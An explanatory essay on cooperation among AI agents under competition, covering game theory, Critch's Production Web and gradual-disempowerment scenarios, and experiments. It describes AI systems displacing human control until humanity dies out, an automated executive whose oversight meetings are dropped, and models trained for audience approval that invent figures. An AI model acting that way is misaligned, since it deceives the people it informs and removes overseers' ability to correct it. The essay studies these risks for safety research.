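# Designing cooperation among AI agents that holds up under competition

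## Social dilemmas, competitive pressure and what counts as robust cooperation

An LLM agent is a large language model that chooses actions, often with tools and memory, to carry out an instruction. People and companies use such agents to write software, shop, negotiate and trade, and one owner's agent increasingly has to deal with agents that work for others. The owners' interests usually overlap but are not identical. For instance, two delivery firms may both save money if their agents share traffic forecasts. But forecasts cost money to prepare, so each firm would save more if its agent got the other's forecasts without preparing any in return.

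Game theorists call a situation a social dilemma when each agent gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. Cooperating means taking an action that benefits the group but leaves the agent itself worse off, and defecting means not taking it. A designer can add a cooperation mechanism, which is a rule or service that gives agents a reason to cooperate. For example, the designer can have the same agents meet repeatedly, let them see each other's records, punish defectors, hand their decisions to a mediator, sign enforceable contracts or read each other's source code, or have an outside authority police them. The difficulty with all of these is that cooperation may not last once someone has a reason to break it.

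The field that studies such problems got its name from *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which proposed "Cooperative AI" as a label for research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. Dafoe and colleagues wrote the paper for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, hoping to connect researchers who had been working on cooperation separately in areas such as multi-agent systems, game theory and human-machine interaction.

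### The prisoner's dilemma

The smallest model of a social dilemma has two players with two choices each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) illustrates it with caps. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and both would rather have two caps than one. Each decides whether to keep their cap or give it to the other. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2. If both give, each ends up with 2, and if both keep, each has 1. If only Bill gives his cap, Rose has both caps, worth 3, and he has nothing.

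| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | you 2, other 2 | you 0, other 3 |
| **You defect** | you 3, other 0 | you 1, other 1 |

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave LLM agents a game in which cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2.

If the partner cooperates, an agent earns 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the agent earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting earns 1 more in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperating. The agent can work this out from its own payoffs alone, and learning that its partner is trustworthy does not change the answer.

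A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, since either agent could defect and get 3 instead of 2. If only one agent cooperates, that agent could defect and get 1 instead of 0. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, because an agent that switched to cooperation alone would get 0 instead of 1. It is the only equilibrium, and both agents get less than they would if both cooperated.

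There are two ways to resist this conclusion. The first is to question the payoffs, which have to count everything the agent is trying to achieve. An agent that also valued its partner's points would be playing a different game. Here, cooperating loses the agent 1 point and gives its partner 2, so an agent that values each of its partner's points at more than half of one of its own does better, by its own values, to cooperate. The second is to question the assumption that the partner's choice stays fixed while the agent deliberates. Some decision theorists think that an agent facing a near-copy of itself should reason that both will choose alike, and should therefore cooperate. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that AI agents may often meet partners built on the same underlying model, so this case matters in practice. It is much less clear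 whether the argument gives an agent any reason to cooperate with a stranger.

Repeating the game also changes it. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a version of the dilemma a hundred times, and the players did not settle into constant defection. John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, replied that the result was little evidence about a single round, because playing a hundred rounds is a different game from playing one.

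### Three players and a common pool

Many dilemmas involve more than two agents, and the usual model for these is the public goods game. In the three-player version that Tewolde and colleagues use, each player starts with one unit and either keeps it or puts it into a pool. Every unit in the pool returns half a unit to each player, whether or not they contributed.

| Others who contribute | You contribute | You keep your unit |
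|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

A contributor gives up 1 unit and gets back 0.5, so keeping the unit leaves a player 0.5 better off in every row. Yet each contributed unit becomes 1.5 units, so the three players end up with 1.5 each if they all contribute and 1 each if nobody does.

*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) calls the half unit the marginal per-capita return, meaning the amount each player gets back per unit in the pool. The game is a dilemma only while this number lies between 1/n and 1, where n is the number of players. Above 1, players gain by contributing, and below 1/n the group gets back less than it puts in, so it is better off without contributions. Adding players makes contributing less attractive if the pool's total yield stays the same. If 1.5 units are split among thirty players, a contributor gets back 0.05, so the net loss from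 contributing one unit rises from 0.5 to 0.95.

In the two-player game, an agent that answers a defecting partner with defection hurts only that partner, but in a public goods game, an agent that stops contributing in protest takes half a unit from everybody, including those who contributed.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Only some failures among agents are social dilemmas. Hammond and colleagues classify the failures by the agents' objectives and by whether their cooperation is desirable.

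Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal. In one experiment, Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, one on American driving conventions, where drivers pull right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian conventions, where they pull left. Neither model had an incentive to block the vehicle, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this fine-tuning.

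Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" broadly, to mean any outcome among agents with partly different goals that could have been better for somebody without being worse for anybody else. Examples include war, an emptied fishery, and mutual defection in a prisoner's dilemma where both agents get 1 and could have had 2. They expect miscoordination to become rarer as agents get better at communicating, but they don't expect the same of conflict, because a more capable agent may just be better at pursuing its owner's advantage. Even agents that serve their owners faithfully can end up in conflict if the owners' interests diverge.

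Collusion is cooperation that harms people outside the group. The payoffs in the table of caps can also describe two shops, where cooperating means keeping prices high and defecting means undercutting. Customers are then better off when both shops defect. A mechanism that sustains cooperation would also sustain this collusion, so whether the mechanism is good depends on who is outside the game and how the cooperation affects them.

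### Payoffs and the single deviator

Competitive pressure is anything that rewards agents for outdoing others or helps them survive by doing so. It can come from the payoffs, from selection that copies agents with high payoffs, or from training that rewards winning. Deliberate sabotage also strains cooperation, though a saboteur need not be competing for anything.

The dominance argument describes the pressure from payoffs, and Nash equilibrium tests whether cooperation withstands it. Cooperation passes if, with the mechanism added to the game, no agent can get a higher payoff by changing its strategy while all the others keep to their cooperative strategies. The test is limited because it considers only one agent deviating at a time and does not show that agents will reach the cooperative equilibrium when the game has several equilibria. In the games with added mechanisms that Tewolde and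 colleagues study, universal defection also remains an equilibrium.

### Copying the highest earners

Selection pressure can arise even if no agent calculates anything, because users try different agents, see which ones earn more, and switch to those. Hammond and colleagues distinguish selection pressure from competition because two fixed agents can compete without users switching between them.

The standard model of selection is the replicator dynamics, in which a type's share grows when it earns more than the population average. If x is the share of cooperators, then

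dx/dt = x (π_C − π̄)

where π_C is what a cooperator earns on average and π̄ is the average over the whole population. Despite its origins in biology, the equation does not need anyone to reproduce. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) explains, the same dynamics follow if each player now and then compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen other player and, when the other did better, copies it with a probability proportional to the gap.

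Take the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with random pairing. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability x and earns 2, and otherwise earns 0, so π_C = 2x. A defector earns 3 with probability x and 1 otherwise, which comes to 1 + 2x. Defectors therefore always earn 1 more, whatever the mix. The population average is x(2x) + (1 − x)(1 + 2x), which simplifies to 1 + x, and the equation becomes

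dx/dt = −x (1 − x)

This is negative for every mixed population. Starting from 90% cooperators, it gives the following path (the unit of time depends on how quickly users switch):

| Time | Share of cooperators | Cooperator earns | Defector earns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1.8 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 2.2 | 50% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 4.4 | 10% | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 6.8 | 1% | 0.02 | 1.02 | 1.01 |

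By the end, a defector earns about 1, less than cooperators earned at the start, even though every switch benefited the user who made it.

Starting with more cooperators only delays the decline. A population that begins at 99.9% cooperation falls to 50% at time 6.9 instead of 2.2. If there are no defectors at all, cooperation continues, because copying cannot introduce a strategy that nobody uses, but even the smallest number of defectors starts the decline. An agent that values its partner's points does not prevent this either, because it keeps cooperating by choice and users who look only at its earnings replace it. The decline depends only on what the agents earn, which makes it a simple case of what Andrew Critch calls an agent-agnostic process, one that tends to reach the same outcome whichever agents carry out its steps.

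The result depends on random pairing. When simulated players meet only their neighbours on a grid, cooperators and defectors can coexist if the temptation to defect is small, although defectors still take over when it is large. Repetition can also change the outcome, because players can then respond to what a partner did before.

Under selection, Nash equilibrium is too lenient a test, because it lets in newcomers that earn exactly as much as the incumbents. For example, a population's strategy might earn 1 against anything, while newcomers earn 1 against the incumbents but 2 against each other. The first newcomer gains nothing by being different, so the population is at a Nash equilibrium, but once there are a few newcomers, they meet and spread. An evolutionarily stable strategy meets a stricter standard. Any newcomer must either earn less against the incumbents than they earn against each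 other, or earn the same but do worse against its own kind than the incumbents do against it. Equivalently, there is some threshold share below which no newcomer can grow. In the one-shot dilemma, cooperation fails this test because a lone defector earns 3 among cooperators who earn 2 from one another, while defection passes because a lone cooperator earns 0 among defectors who earn 1.

### Training and sabotage

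Selection acts only on agents that already exist, whereas training can produce new ones. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model play many games and adjusts it toward the actions that brought more reward. If the reward is the model's own score, the model will tend to learn to exploit whatever weaknesses its partners have, including ones that no existing agent exploits. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) found that language models trained this way drifted toward defection.

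An agent is robust against exploitation if it stops cooperating once it has evidence that its partner is uncooperative. To test this, researchers can freeze the agent and train an opponent against it. If the agent cooperates unconditionally, the opponent will learn to defect, because defecting against a cooperator earns 3 and mutual cooperation earns only 2. An agent that always defects cannot be exploited in this way, but it earns only 1 against another of its kind, so the test should also measure whether the pair gains from cooperating. It is also worth training the cooperative agent further on its own score to see whether it keeps cooperating.

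A saboteur is harder to plan for, because it may be willing to lose points. Suppose three agents play the public goods game repeatedly, and each contributes as long as everyone contributed in the round before. An agent that wants points and expects several more rounds has good reason to keep contributing, since holding back gains it 0.5 points once but loses it 0.5 in every later round. A saboteur can hold back anyway, and doing so once ends the cooperation and reduces the other two agents' payoffs from 1.5 to 1 per round for the rest of the game. The equilibrium test doesn't rule this out, because it only rules out profitable deviations.

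Testing for sabotage means adding agents that aim to do damage, then measuring how much the other agents lose and how far the losses spread. Hammond and colleagues warn that an agent that performs well among partners with similar objectives may not be robust to malicious ones. As of February 2025, they knew of no security testing of leading models that went beyond individual systems.

### Cooperation among friendly agents

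Cooperation is robust to the extent that it survives a specific pressure. An arrangement can withstand selfish agents but fail against saboteurs, so calling it robust means little without naming the pressure.

A high rate of cooperation does not show that cooperation is robust. In one group, agents might always cooperate, while in another they cooperate until a partner defects and then defect in return. Without a defector, both groups cooperate in every round and every agent earns 2, so observing them cannot tell them apart. A defector that joins the first group earns 3 in every round for as long as it keeps defecting. In the second group, it earns 3 from each partner once and 1 after that.

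An average can also understate how well a mechanism works. A mechanism may score badly in a mixed population because some agents play it poorly, and users might soon abandon those agents. Tewolde and colleagues therefore report an agent's average payoff across all match-ups separately from its payoff after a thousand steps of replicator dynamics. In the one-shot dilemma, selection lowered the average payoff of the population that started at 90% cooperation from 1.9 out of a possible 2 to about 1.

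## Processes that run the same way whichever agents take part

When users copy the highest earners in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, cooperation dies out whatever the agents' motives. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that whole economies can behave similarly. He told several stories in which AI leads to human extinction although no single person, company or AI system is the cause. He wanted readers to focus on the robust agent-agnostic processes behind these stories rather than on the characters.

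### A walk to a restaurant

Critch's everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. It is also agent-agnostic, because whoever is at the front chooses the path and the people at the back follow, and the people at the front can change several times along the way.

If you persuade only one of the walkers to stay away from the restaurant, her friends may change her mind back, so it can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else. Critch thinks some harmful processes involving AI may be similar. Fixing or shutting down one AI system or company may not stop such a process, and may even be harder than changing the structure in which all the systems and companies operate.

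A robust process probably has a control loop, which pushes it back on course after a disturbance. On the walk, this is people's wish to stay together, and in a market it can be competition. Companies with faster and cheaper methods win business from the others, so production moves toward those methods no matter who invents them or adopts them first. Critch suggested that "resilient" might be a better word than "robust", since such a process recovers from disturbances. He also advised against treating the process itself as an agent.

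An "agent-agnostic" process can survive the loss or replacement of some participants, but Critch does not say how many. The agents still matter, because if everyone in the group loses their appetite, nobody arrives at the restaurant.

Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who gave Critch input on the concept, says that in an agent-agnostic process, roles such as producer and consumer explain the major decisions better than facts about particular firms do. To understand how such a process might fail, he would therefore look at whether the market has monopolies or unions, and whether the industry is likely to capture its regulator.

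The concept also applies outside markets. In one of Critch's stories, two countries use AI to detect attacks, and each threatens to annihilate the other if attacked. In one version the system retaliates automatically, and in another, people read its warnings and have orders to retaliate. A malfunction leads to a catastrophic war in both versions. Human control makes no difference here because the people are ordered to respond as the automatic system would. Critch accepts that more reliable detectors would help, but the countries' habit of answering threats with threats is also an essential cause of the war.

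### The Production Web

Critch's main story begins with a new algorithm that combines language processing and planning. Software companies use it to build assistants for managers, who find that the assistants can manage their staff directly. Companies that do not automate fall behind. The most automated companies, in sectors such as materials, construction and utilities, increasingly trade with one another until the group can operate without anything from other companies. Critch calls this group the Production Web.

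At first people benefit, because goods are very cheap and workers who lose their jobs get generous retirement packages. But board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. A legal case is also hard to bring, because antitrust law is concerned with harm to consumers, who are getting plenty of cheap goods. By the time people are certain that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot stop them. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

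Critch then changes who does what. In a second version, companies automate engineering first, and one of them later builds software that takes over management. In a third, some banks automate themselves to keep up and win the companies' business, whereas in the original the companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies. In every version, automation increases, human control shrinks and people eventually die out. An observer who understood the competitive pressure could predict that machines would end up managing the money, even without knowing whether the banks would adapt or lose their customers.

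Governments also respond in the third version, by demanding regular reports on what the companies spend and how their objectives benefit society. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and those countries' output and exports boom. Stricter countries then loosen their own rules or lose importance. Some citizens ask their governments to shut the companies down, but the governments see no way to do so without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

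The countries in this version also face a social dilemma. Each gains by loosening its rules, but all would be safer if none did. Governments that could have restrained the companies are therefore under competitive pressure too.

### The argument in four steps

The stories are illustrations, and Critch offers no data or formal model to show how likely they are. The argument behind them has four steps:

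1. Competition removes companies that give up output for the sake of other values.
2. Other companies take over the work of those that drop out.
3. An AI system that serves its owner well does not thereby succeed in bargaining with the owner's rivals.
4. To avoid the bad outcome, people therefore have to change the process, because improving the agents one by one will not be enough.

In the comments under the post, readers challenged every step. Two of the main critics were Paul Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy, who both work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Most of the debate was about the simplest case, one AI system serving one owner.

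### What it costs to put other values first

Christiano agreed that competition pushes companies to produce and reinvest, but he thought that preserving human values would cost them very little. He estimated that if everybody else saved 99% of their income and you saved only 95%, spending the rest on things you care about, your share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold.

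The loss may be smaller still. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction saved, yours grows by a factor of 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900, and you keep 69% of your original share. The same formula gives very different results for people who save much less:

| You save | Your wealth grows | You keep this much of your original share |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6,900-fold | 69% |
| 50% | 105-fold | 1% |
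| 25% | 10-fold | 0.1% |

The outcome therefore depends largely on how big the sacrifice has to be. Christiano put the world's savings rate at only 25% when he wrote, so people who kept spending at that rate would lose nearly all their influence to rivals who saved almost everything. But he thought keeping people safe and as well off as today would take only a small part of a rapidly growing economy. He added that taxes typically move far more from high savers to low savers than low savers lose through this kind of competition.

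Agents can also lose share without being removed. Even someone who saves 25% ends up ten times richer, provided others respect their property. Christiano thought the more obvious danger was that others would not respect it, for example because a fast-growing bloc went to war with a slower one. In that case he would want to discuss treaties that could prevent the war.

The replicator dynamics have the same feature. If cooperating lowered an agent's payoff by 0.1 points instead of 1, cooperation would take 44 units of time to fall from 90% to 10%, instead of 4.4. It would still disappear eventually, but people would have ten times as long to intervene.

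Critch agreed that supporting humans would be a small burden in the long run. He worried that before then, competitors that care only about power might quickly pull ahead. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A group within one starts to put efficiency first and makes its culture productive enough to threaten the other, which then lets a similar group grow to keep up. Each change is too small to make the leaders meet and agree on limits.

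Christiano asked why the power-seekers would pull ahead, since people who care about human flourishing can also invest to gain influence. Critch replied that their easiest way to do so would often be to invest in the power-seekers or copy them. He argued that the power-seekers could then coordinate easily, because they all want the same thing. Christiano doubted this too. He argued that an American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with Chinese competitors would do worse than one that charged for them, so competition should not favour sharing.

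Christiano's argument is stronger, because Critch never says how large the early advantage is or exactly where it comes from. A reviewer of Critch's post raised a related doubt. Almost all the stories assume a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available, but big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can turn against companies that automate.

### Who takes over the vacant role

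If one coffee shop closes, another can easily take its customers, but far fewer organisations can take the place of a leading AI developer or a great power. Carl Shulman pointed out in a 2021 comment that the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion of the world's output of over $130 trillion, and China produced more than $14 trillion. AI and computing were even more concentrated.

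Shulman argued that this makes an agreement feasible. These governments already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. Honest and capable AI advisers would warn leaders that unregulated AI could kill everybody, including the leaders themselves. The major powers are few enough to bargain with one another, and rich enough to give up a good deal of output while staying ahead of smaller countries. A small country that loosened its rules to attract companies would then face opposition from the major powers.

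Critch asked Shulman how confident he was that the United States and China would not race to the bottom. Critch saw at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity went extinct, and at most about a 3% chance that a single agency would take over the world. Shulman agreed that the two countries might wreck the world by knowingly taking huge risks, even with aligned advisers, but thought they probably would not. He said this could change if AI let small firms and countries match the great powers before the great powers could stop them.

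Critch's second step is therefore weakest where power is most concentrated. If only two countries can fill a role, who governs them matters a great deal, and persuading both may be enough to stop the process.

### Loyal agents with rival owners

Christiano mainly asked how a company whose AI serves its shareholders would lose control of what it earns. He argued that such a company could automate fully, trade with the others and produce as efficiently as they do, while still holding the proceeds for its shareholders, who need food, water and oxygen. If oxygen ran short, an aligned AI should work as hard to secure it as other machines work to build factories. An aligned chief executive that saw the disaster coming should tell the board. Christiano concluded that the story requires AI systems that fail their owners, a conclusion Kosoy had also reached.

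Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees and that it is dangerous to treat "almost aligned" as "aligned". If you multiply 1 by itself a million times, you still have 1, but if you do the same with 0.9999, you get practically nothing. The comparison works only if small errors accumulate. This could happen if each AI system handed its work to another slightly less faithful one, but it need not happen if owners regularly correct their systems.

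Critch expected competition to stop those corrections. In his account, an automated chief executive at first meets its board regularly, and the board's feedback keeps its decisions close to what the members want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to skip them. The executive warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but the companies fail to reach an agreement.

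Critch mentions antitrust law as an obstacle to such an agreement. A promise by rival companies to slow down together may look much like a cartel, even if its purpose is to keep people in control. Gilbert, by contrast, thinks market failures in AI might require new grounds for antitrust enforcement. A policy that broke up monopolies but blocked every agreement to slow down could leave boards under the same pressure.

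Christiano replied that an AI that needs constant supervision to stay loyal is already misaligned. It keeps the board happy with each decision while moving further from what the board really wants, which is what alignment research tries to prevent. Another commenter suggested that the disagreement depends on how much work a check-in takes. If a single team can do one in a couple of days, it is reasonable to call the AI slightly misaligned and blame competition for the skipped check-ins. If each one takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, Christiano's description fits better.

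Neither side thought that loyalty to an owner guarantees successful bargaining. A commenter gave the example of two AI systems that put 90% of their weight on human values and 10% on controlling resources. If their training has taught them to play Nash equilibria, and the only equilibrium is a ruthless contest for resources that makes the Earth uninhabitable, they will end up in that contest despite the weight they put on human values. The commenter added that an AI that chose its actions by predicting what people would approve of should avoid this contest.

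Kosoy suggested that people could leave the design of cooperation to AI systems that already serve their owners. Even uncooperative systems would have a reason to make themselves cooperative if they saw a small chance that their peers would do the same. She therefore thought it plausible that solving alignment between one system and one owner would be enough, though she also wanted more research.

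This reason to change does not exist in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where an agent that cooperates unconditionally loses a point whatever its partner does. The agents need some way to cooperate only if their partner does too, for example by reading each other's source code. If they have one, Kosoy's suggestion is much more promising.

Critch partly answered this in his exchange with Christiano. He expected machines to bargain successfully over simple objectives, such as maximising production, and to fail over complex ones, such as safeguarding human values. He gave no evidence that capable AI systems would have this weakness. Timing may be a more serious difficulty, because future AI systems cannot negotiate an agreement that people need before those systems exist. Shulman agreed with Kosoy that aligned and intelligent systems could do much of the research on cooperation, but he thought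 the more important coordination problems would arise earlier, among the humans developing AI.

### What a designer would have to change

Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, concluded that the Production Web story needs failures of both alignment and coordination, and that it would no longer be very plausible if either failure were much less severe. Critch agreed. The fourth step is therefore too strong as a general rule, because sufficiently good alignment could also prevent the disaster. In his post, Critch calls work on the agents and work on the process complementary and "arguably necessary".

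Critch and Christiano still disagreed about where an additional researcher could do the most good. Critch thought companies would pay for alignment anyway, because they want their products to follow instructions. But he expected them to stop once a system was reliable enough to give its owner an advantage, which may be well short of what is safe when many such systems interact. Christiano replied that few people were working on alignment at the time, so each could make a large difference, and that many customers would be satisfied with systems that only appeared to do a good job. Researchers can test part of this dispute by putting well-behaved agents under bad rules and badly behaved agents under good ones.

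A designer can test for such a process by swapping some of the agents or changing the order of the steps, then checking whether the outcome stays the same. If it does, the designer should look for the control loop and try to weaken it or set another one against it. Critch regards this as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules so that people pursuing their own aims produce a good result. He proposes reducing competitive pressure to a "more tolerable level" and introducing demonstrably more cooperative ways of interacting. Mediators and enforceable contracts are possible examples.

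Critch does not say what a tolerable level is. The level is easy to find in the one-shot dilemma, where defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating and the rules have to remove that advantage. For real industries, somebody would have to work out how much a company loses by keeping people in control and how much it can lose before rivals displace it. He acknowledges that this needs more work in each area of production. He also leaves open what evidence would convince the people involved that a new arrangement is more cooperative than the old one.

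Agent-agnostic processes can also be beneficial. Critch's example is regulatory markets, which Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed in 2019. Competition in these markets would produce solutions to AI risks, so that regulation could keep pace with technology that many different people develop. Critch endorses the proposal as an attempt to create a robust process that protects society. If one regulator failed to keep up, a better one could take its place, much as faster companies replace slower ones in the Production Web.

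Whether this protects anybody depends on what the regulators compete for. If every AI company had to hire a private regulator but could choose which one, companies would prefer cheap and lenient regulators. Regulators would then loosen their standards to win clients, just as the countries do in Critch's third version. To avoid this, a government could measure how much harm each regulator's clients caused and exclude regulators with bad results. This would work only if the government could measure that harm and resist pressure from the same companies.

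### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, the most detailed later version of the argument, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) include governments and culture in the process. They argue that people could permanently lose influence over society through a series of small advances in AI, without any AI system planning a takeover. Like Critch, they expect those who resist the pressure to replace people with machines to lose out to those who do not. They also hold that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent this.

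Kulveit and colleagues mainly add an explanation of why economies and states serve people at all. They think voting, strikes and boycotts help, but that it matters even more that these systems have always needed human work. Labour has received about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumers account for around 70% of spending. If AI does most of the work, less money will go to workers, and companies will have less reason to make what workers want. A company may therefore stop serving most people without changing its objective, because they will no longer be its best customers.

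This partly answers Christiano's question about the proceeds. Shareholders may keep receiving income while people who live by their work lose theirs. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might still benefit from owning capital or from government payments, but doubt that this would preserve people's influence. They cite Beren Millidge, who points out that the English landed aristocracy entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

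Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to states, which have depended on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. Governments that live on oil revenue tend to be less responsive to their citizens, and a government that lived on taxes from AI companies might be similar. This is a problem for the replies that relied on taxes and powerful governments. If the state supports people who no longer earn anything, they become more dependent on a government that has less need of them. They describe this as shifting the burden, because the attempt to fix the economy leaves people relying entirely on the state.

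Critch's stories end in extinction, whereas Kulveit and colleagues allow for a milder case in which people stay rich but have little say in what happens. In their more extreme case, people cannot afford land, energy or other necessities, and could go extinct as a result.

Their remedies include measuring how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, limiting AI autonomy in some areas, taxing AI revenue and giving people AI delegates that represent their interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. The more a rule costs, the more companies gain by evading it, and countries without the rule may grow faster. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

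Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this kind include only feedback that makes the problem worse. People also notice what a new technology is doing to them, form movements and fight over it, which can slow or reverse a trend. The criticism is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would coordinate to stop the process, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. But neither they nor Critch estimate how strong the resistance would be compared with the pressure to automate. In Critch's third version, resistance comes when so many people depend on the companies that stopping them would mean civil war. Jedlička expects major social conflict before or during the spread of AI, when people could still change its course.

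## What AI agents do when they compete without safeguards

Critch's stories suggest that competition can push companies into harmful choices that nobody wanted. El and Zou (2025) tested a small version of this idea in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained language models to win over an audience, then checked whether the models had become less honest. The paper's title comes from *Meditations on Moloch*, Scott Alexander's essay about competition that destroys what the competitors value.

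### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each source text, a model wrote two versions, and twenty people simulated by GPT-4o-mini, each with a different personality, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to imitate the version that most of the simulated people preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what each person thought of the two versions.

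The table shows how text feedback affected results for products, candidates and articles the models had not seen in training. A win rate of 50% would mean the audience liked the trained and untrained models equally. GPT-4o checked the texts for misleading sales claims and invented figures (numbers not in the source).

| Task and model | Win rate against untrained model | Problem | Before training | After training |
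|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | misleading claims | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | misleading claims | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | invented figures | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | invented figures | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | invented figures | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | invented figures | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Qwen's social media posts gained the most audience approval, but their rate of invented figures nearly tripled. In one example, a trained model raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Llama's posts also won more often but contained fewer invented figures than before, so a model can become more popular without becoming less accurate.

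The evidence on sales is weaker. Llama's misleading pitches increased by about three in a thousand, which is less than the variation El and Zou found when they repeated the check on the untrained model (1.8% to 2.5%). Their abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these numbers come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% raised misleading claims by only 5.7%.

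The results also depend on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misleading pitches and populist campaign language still became more common on average, but invented figures in campaign speeches did not.

The prompts always told the models to stay true to the product description, the biography or the facts. These instructions did not prevent the increases, but they may have made them smaller. El and Zou could have tested this by training other models without the instructions.

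The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they could not tell when a feature was invented. Real customers can sometimes check, and may punish a seller who lies. But in a test, human participants also preferred the trained Llama's pitches, choosing them 520 times out of 925 (56%).

A seller who trains a model this way takes customers from one who does not. If both do it, they will presumably split the customers evenly again, and the customers will face more false claims. El and Zou did not test this case.

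### Thinking longer and cooperating less

Models can also become less cooperative without being trained to win. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) found this by comparing models that reason before answering with similar models that do not. In its prisoner's dilemma, each player keeps 100 points or gives them to the other, who receives double. The payoffs are 100 times those in the example with the caps. In its public goods game, four players each keep or contribute 100 points, and every contribution returns 50 points to each player. Each model played a single round of each game 100 times.

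| Model without reasoning → with reasoning | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Cooperated in public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

Claude hardly changed, so reasoning does not always make a model selfish. The paired models may also differ in other ways, so Li and Shirado added reasoning to GPT-4o alone. The model contributed in 96% of public goods games when it answered directly, but in only 33% when it first had to write out fifteen steps of reasoning. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again reduced cooperation by 58%.

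If a player wants only points, keeping them is the correct choice in a single round. But Li and Shirado did not tell the models to maximise their points. They explained the options and said that everything else, including future interaction, was uncertain. The models had to choose their own goal, and in one trial GPT-4o's reasoning ended with a step about ensuring its self-interest.

Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o and o1 agents play ten rounds of the public goods game in groups of four, without telling them that there would be more than one round. Groups made up entirely of GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, while all-o1 groups earned 740. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o began by cooperating 95% of the time and o1 20%. Their cooperation rates gradually moved closer together, but overall cooperation fell below 50%. o1 earned more than GPT-4o within mixed groups, so a user who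 compared only those earnings would choose o1, even though groups with more o1 agents earned less.

The o1 model was also less willing to give up points to punish someone who had taken points from a third player. It did so in 59 of 100 trials, compared with 98 for GPT-4o. The DeepSeek and Claude reasoning models punished more than their counterparts in some games and less in others.

Changing agents' instructions can make them more cooperative. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had Gemini Pro agents bid for shares of a resource, with each agent's share proportional to its bid. Suppose the whole resource is worth 2 to either of two agents. At the Nash equilibrium, both bid 0.5, and each receives half the resource and gains 0.5 after subtracting its bid. If both bid only 0.1, each still gets half but gains 0.9. The low bids are hard to sustain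 because an agent that raised its bid to 0.35 while the other stayed at 0.1 would gain about 1.2.

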